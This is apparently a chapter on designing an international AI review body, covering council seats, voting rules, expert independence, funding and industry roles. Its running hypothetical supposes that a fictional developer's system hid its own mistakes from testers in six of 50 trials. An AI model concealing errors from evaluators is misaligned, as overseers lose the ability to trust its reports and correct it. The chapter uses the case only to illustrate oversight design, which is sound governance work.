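An AI body could designate members by their frontier computing power or by the quality of their national institutes for testing AI. The first criterion might favor the United Arab Emirates, and the second might favor Britain. Someone other than the current members should measure these, or members could keep designating themselves. The founders should also choose the number of seats carefully, because it can be hard to change later. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an expansion of its Board to 43 seats, but too few of them have ratified it for it to take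 effect.

The IAEA has lasted for decades, which shows that both powerful and weak states can accept this arrangement. It is less clear whether the mixed seats improve the agency's decisions, because no similar nuclear agency has a different kind of board.

### One recommendation under three voting rules

Suppose an AI body has a council of 30 states, ten designated for their AI industries and 20 elected. Its reviewers have found that the newest system from Lindqvist, one of the fictional developers, hid its own mistakes from testers in six of 50 trials. They propose that Lindqvist wait three months before using the system to write code for its successor. The council votes as follows.

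| Members | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten designated states | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Twenty elected states | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All thirty | 21 | 7 | 2 |

The same votes produce different results under different rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More votes for than against | Adopted, 21 to 7 |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Rejected, because seven states object |
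| Double majority | More votes for than against in each group | Rejected, because the designated states vote 5 to 4 against |

A simple majority is the easiest rule to satisfy, but most of the states that would have to apply the recommendation opposed it, and they might ignore the next one as well. Under the double majority, supporters need to change only one vote among the designated states. If they shortened the wait to six weeks and one opponent switched sides, the designated states would approve the recommendation by 5 to 4. Consensus would require concessions to all seven opponents, including any that were trying to protect Lindqvist for commercial reasons.

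Consensus can also stop a treaty that nearly everyone wants. In August 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where it needed only a majority, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Majority voting can therefore get a treaty adopted over a state's objection, but that state can still refuse to sign it, as India did.

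A veto for the largest AI powers would let them protect their own developers. If the United States and China each had one, the council could act only on projects in countries with few developers. A milder rule would let a developer's home state speak in the debate but not vote on that developer. The UN Charter requires Security Council members to abstain on some disputes to which they are parties, though the Security Council has rarely applied this rule in recent decades. An AI treaty would need to make someone other than the council, such as the body's judges, responsible for enforcing such a rule.

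The wording of the question can matter more than the voting rule. If the council had to vote on whether to reject the recommendation, the recommendation would stand in all three cases, because only seven states want to reject it, there is no consensus for rejection, and the elected group firmly opposes rejection. The Seabed Authority protects its experts' favourable advice in a similar way.

Trade disputes offer a test of this reversal. Before 1995, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But since the appeals body stopped working in 2019, losing countries have been able to postpone a ruling indefinitely by appealing, because the body has no judges to hear the case. Reversing the rule evidently changes results, as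 long as opponents cannot disable the next step.

The simplest option for an advisory body is to let reviewers publish recommendations without a vote by governments. Binding decisions need more political support. A double majority would suit an order to stop a running project. A refusal before training could stand unless two thirds of the council voted to overturn it, as in the four-stage charter. In the Lindqvist case, 28 states voted for or against, so opponents would need 19 votes to overturn a refusal and have seven. People still disagree about how well either rule would work for AI.

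### Keeping governments out of the findings

Whichever rule the council uses, it should not vote on whether the system hid its mistakes in six of 50 trials, which is a factual question that testers can check by repeating the trials. Governments have to decide whether that rate is tolerable and whether three months is a reasonable delay, because reviewers have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

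The climate panel's member governments approve every line of its summary for policymakers. In April 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the figures might have affected who had to do more in the coming climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, but fewer officials read that. However, a government that has approved every line of the summary cannot easily reject the science later.

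In the Iranian case, the IAEA kept the two tasks further apart. At the end of May 2025, its director general reported what inspectors had found, and two weeks later the Board decided what those findings meant for Iran's legal duties. An AI body could follow the same order, with the added safeguard that reviewers publish their finding, including any disagreement among them, before the council begins its debate. Governments could still reject the proposed remedy, but without changing the evidence.

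The reviewers would also have to separate their findings from their judgments about acceptable risk, so that the council can tell which it is voting on. For example, "The system hid mistakes in six of 50 trials" is a finding, while "The system is too dangerous to use" combines a finding with a judgment.

### Choosing and protecting the experts

An expert who fears dismissal may soften a finding about a powerful member. In April 2002 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention dismissed José Bustani, the head of the organisation that carries out its inspections, at the request of the United States. The American government accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani believed it wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have allowed inspectors into the country before the war. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, so about a third of the parties were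 enough to remove him. The next year an international labour tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but the ruling came too late to restore him to the job.

Judges at the International Court of Justice have much stronger protection, because only a unanimous decision of their fellow judges can remove one. An AI body could give reviewers a similar safeguard against dismissal for unpopular findings. If reviewers served a single term of about six years, they would have no reason to please governments in the hope of reappointment. An independent committee could select candidates for their technical ability, and the council could then choose among them to get a reasonable spread of countries.

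Formal rules may not be enough to keep the body independent of its member states. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared about 50 international organisations, using government evaluations and a survey of their staff. Those that were free in practice from interference by member states generally performed better, but formal independence did not guarantee independence in practice. Organisations were more independent in practice when their work was technically complex and when they had strong partnerships with groups outside government. An AI body's work would be technically complex, and it could partner with universities and independent testers. The comparison covers one period and cannot rule out that some organisations gained independence because they performed well.

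Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, since many qualified reviewers come from AI developers and some still own shares in one. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sensibly lets a scientist with a relevant conflict attend as an "invited specialist", who may explain the evidence but may not draft the assessment or vote on it. Similarly, a former Lindqvist engineer could explain how Lindqvist trains its systems without helping to decide whether the newest one is safe. Regular reviewers should sell their shares in AI companies and wait perhaps two years after leaving the body before joining a developer.

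The body should publish reviewers' names and interests. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) withheld the names of the experts advising it on declaring emergencies, to shield them from pressure. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, then reported that some WHO flu advisers had received money from drug companies. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy, which had made the suspicion harder to disprove. For AI, some reviewers may need security protection, but the body can provide that without hiding their financial interests.

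### Money without leverage

A member state can weaken a body by withholding its funding. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, lost 22 per cent of its budget in 2011, when the United States stopped paying after members admitted Palestine. An AI body with one dominant contributor could face a similar threat when it criticised that contributor's leading developer. States could reduce this risk by capping each member's share of the budget at, say, 10 per cent and keeping a reserve equal to a year's costs.

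Developers could pay instead. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills collect money directly from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. For AI, the treaty could set a levy of 1 per cent on the computing cost of each run above the threshold. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, using Quillon's 200,000 chips for 100 days would cost $960 million, so the company would owe $9.6 million. Ten such runs a year would raise $96 million.

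The oil funds show that such a levy can support an international organisation for decades, but they pay compensation and do not judge their contributors. A review body would need more independence from the developers that fund it. The treaty should fix the levy's rate, and developers should pay it into a common account whatever the review's outcome. The body would still lose income in any year when it stopped several large runs, so it would need the reserve to avoid having a financial reason to approve them.

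### What companies should and should not do

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, so excluding them would make the reviews worse. The ozone treaty's technical panels relied heavily on engineers from industry. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), environmental policy scholar Edward Parson credits these panels with identifying ways to replace ozone-depleting chemicals faster than negotiators had expected. Many of the engineers' employers could profit from the substitutes, which gave them a reason to share what they knew. AI developers also have a reason to share methods of containing a dangerous system, since an accident at one company can bring stricter rules for all. They have much less reason to say that a rival's training run, or their own, should not go ahead.

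Companies could therefore help write testing standards, answer questions and reply publicly to findings. They should have no vote on an individual project and no role in selecting its reviewers. The International Labour Organization gives employers votes, but it gives workers the same number and governments as many as both combined. If AI developers wanted votes on general standards, drafters would have to decide who should get votes to balance theirs. Security researchers, hospitals, AI users and people whose jobs are at risk all have a claim, and no single organisation represents them all.

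### What the other states would gain

Most UN members have no frontier developer and may never have one. They would join sooner if membership brought them something useful, as the Montreal Protocol did with its ozone fund. That fund is run by an executive committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. The committee spends money but does not assess the science. A similarly separate fund for AI would avoid the conflict of having one body both promote the technology and review it.

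Belfield gives two examples of how to share AI's benefits, a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The head of the 2025 Paris AI summit took both proposals from a French government commission. The body could offer cheaper benefits. It could warn a member's power companies about a weakness before a developer released a system able to exploit it, train local testers and place some of them in review teams. A country without a team that responds to computer attacks might gain more from help setting one up than from early access to a model that could carry out such attacks.

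States without developers can also bargain over terms before they join. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO, because drug companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Four years later governments agreed on a framework under which manufacturers pay the WHO $28 million a year and promise it some of their vaccines in a pandemic. Indonesia had leverage because withholding the samples put other countries at risk. Most governments have no equivalent for AI, but some have sites and electricity for data centres, and large countries such as India and Brazil have markets that developers want. They could ask for seats and assistance in return for giving access only to developers that submit to the body's review. They would have the most leverage while the treaty was still being negotiated and the founders needed their signatures.
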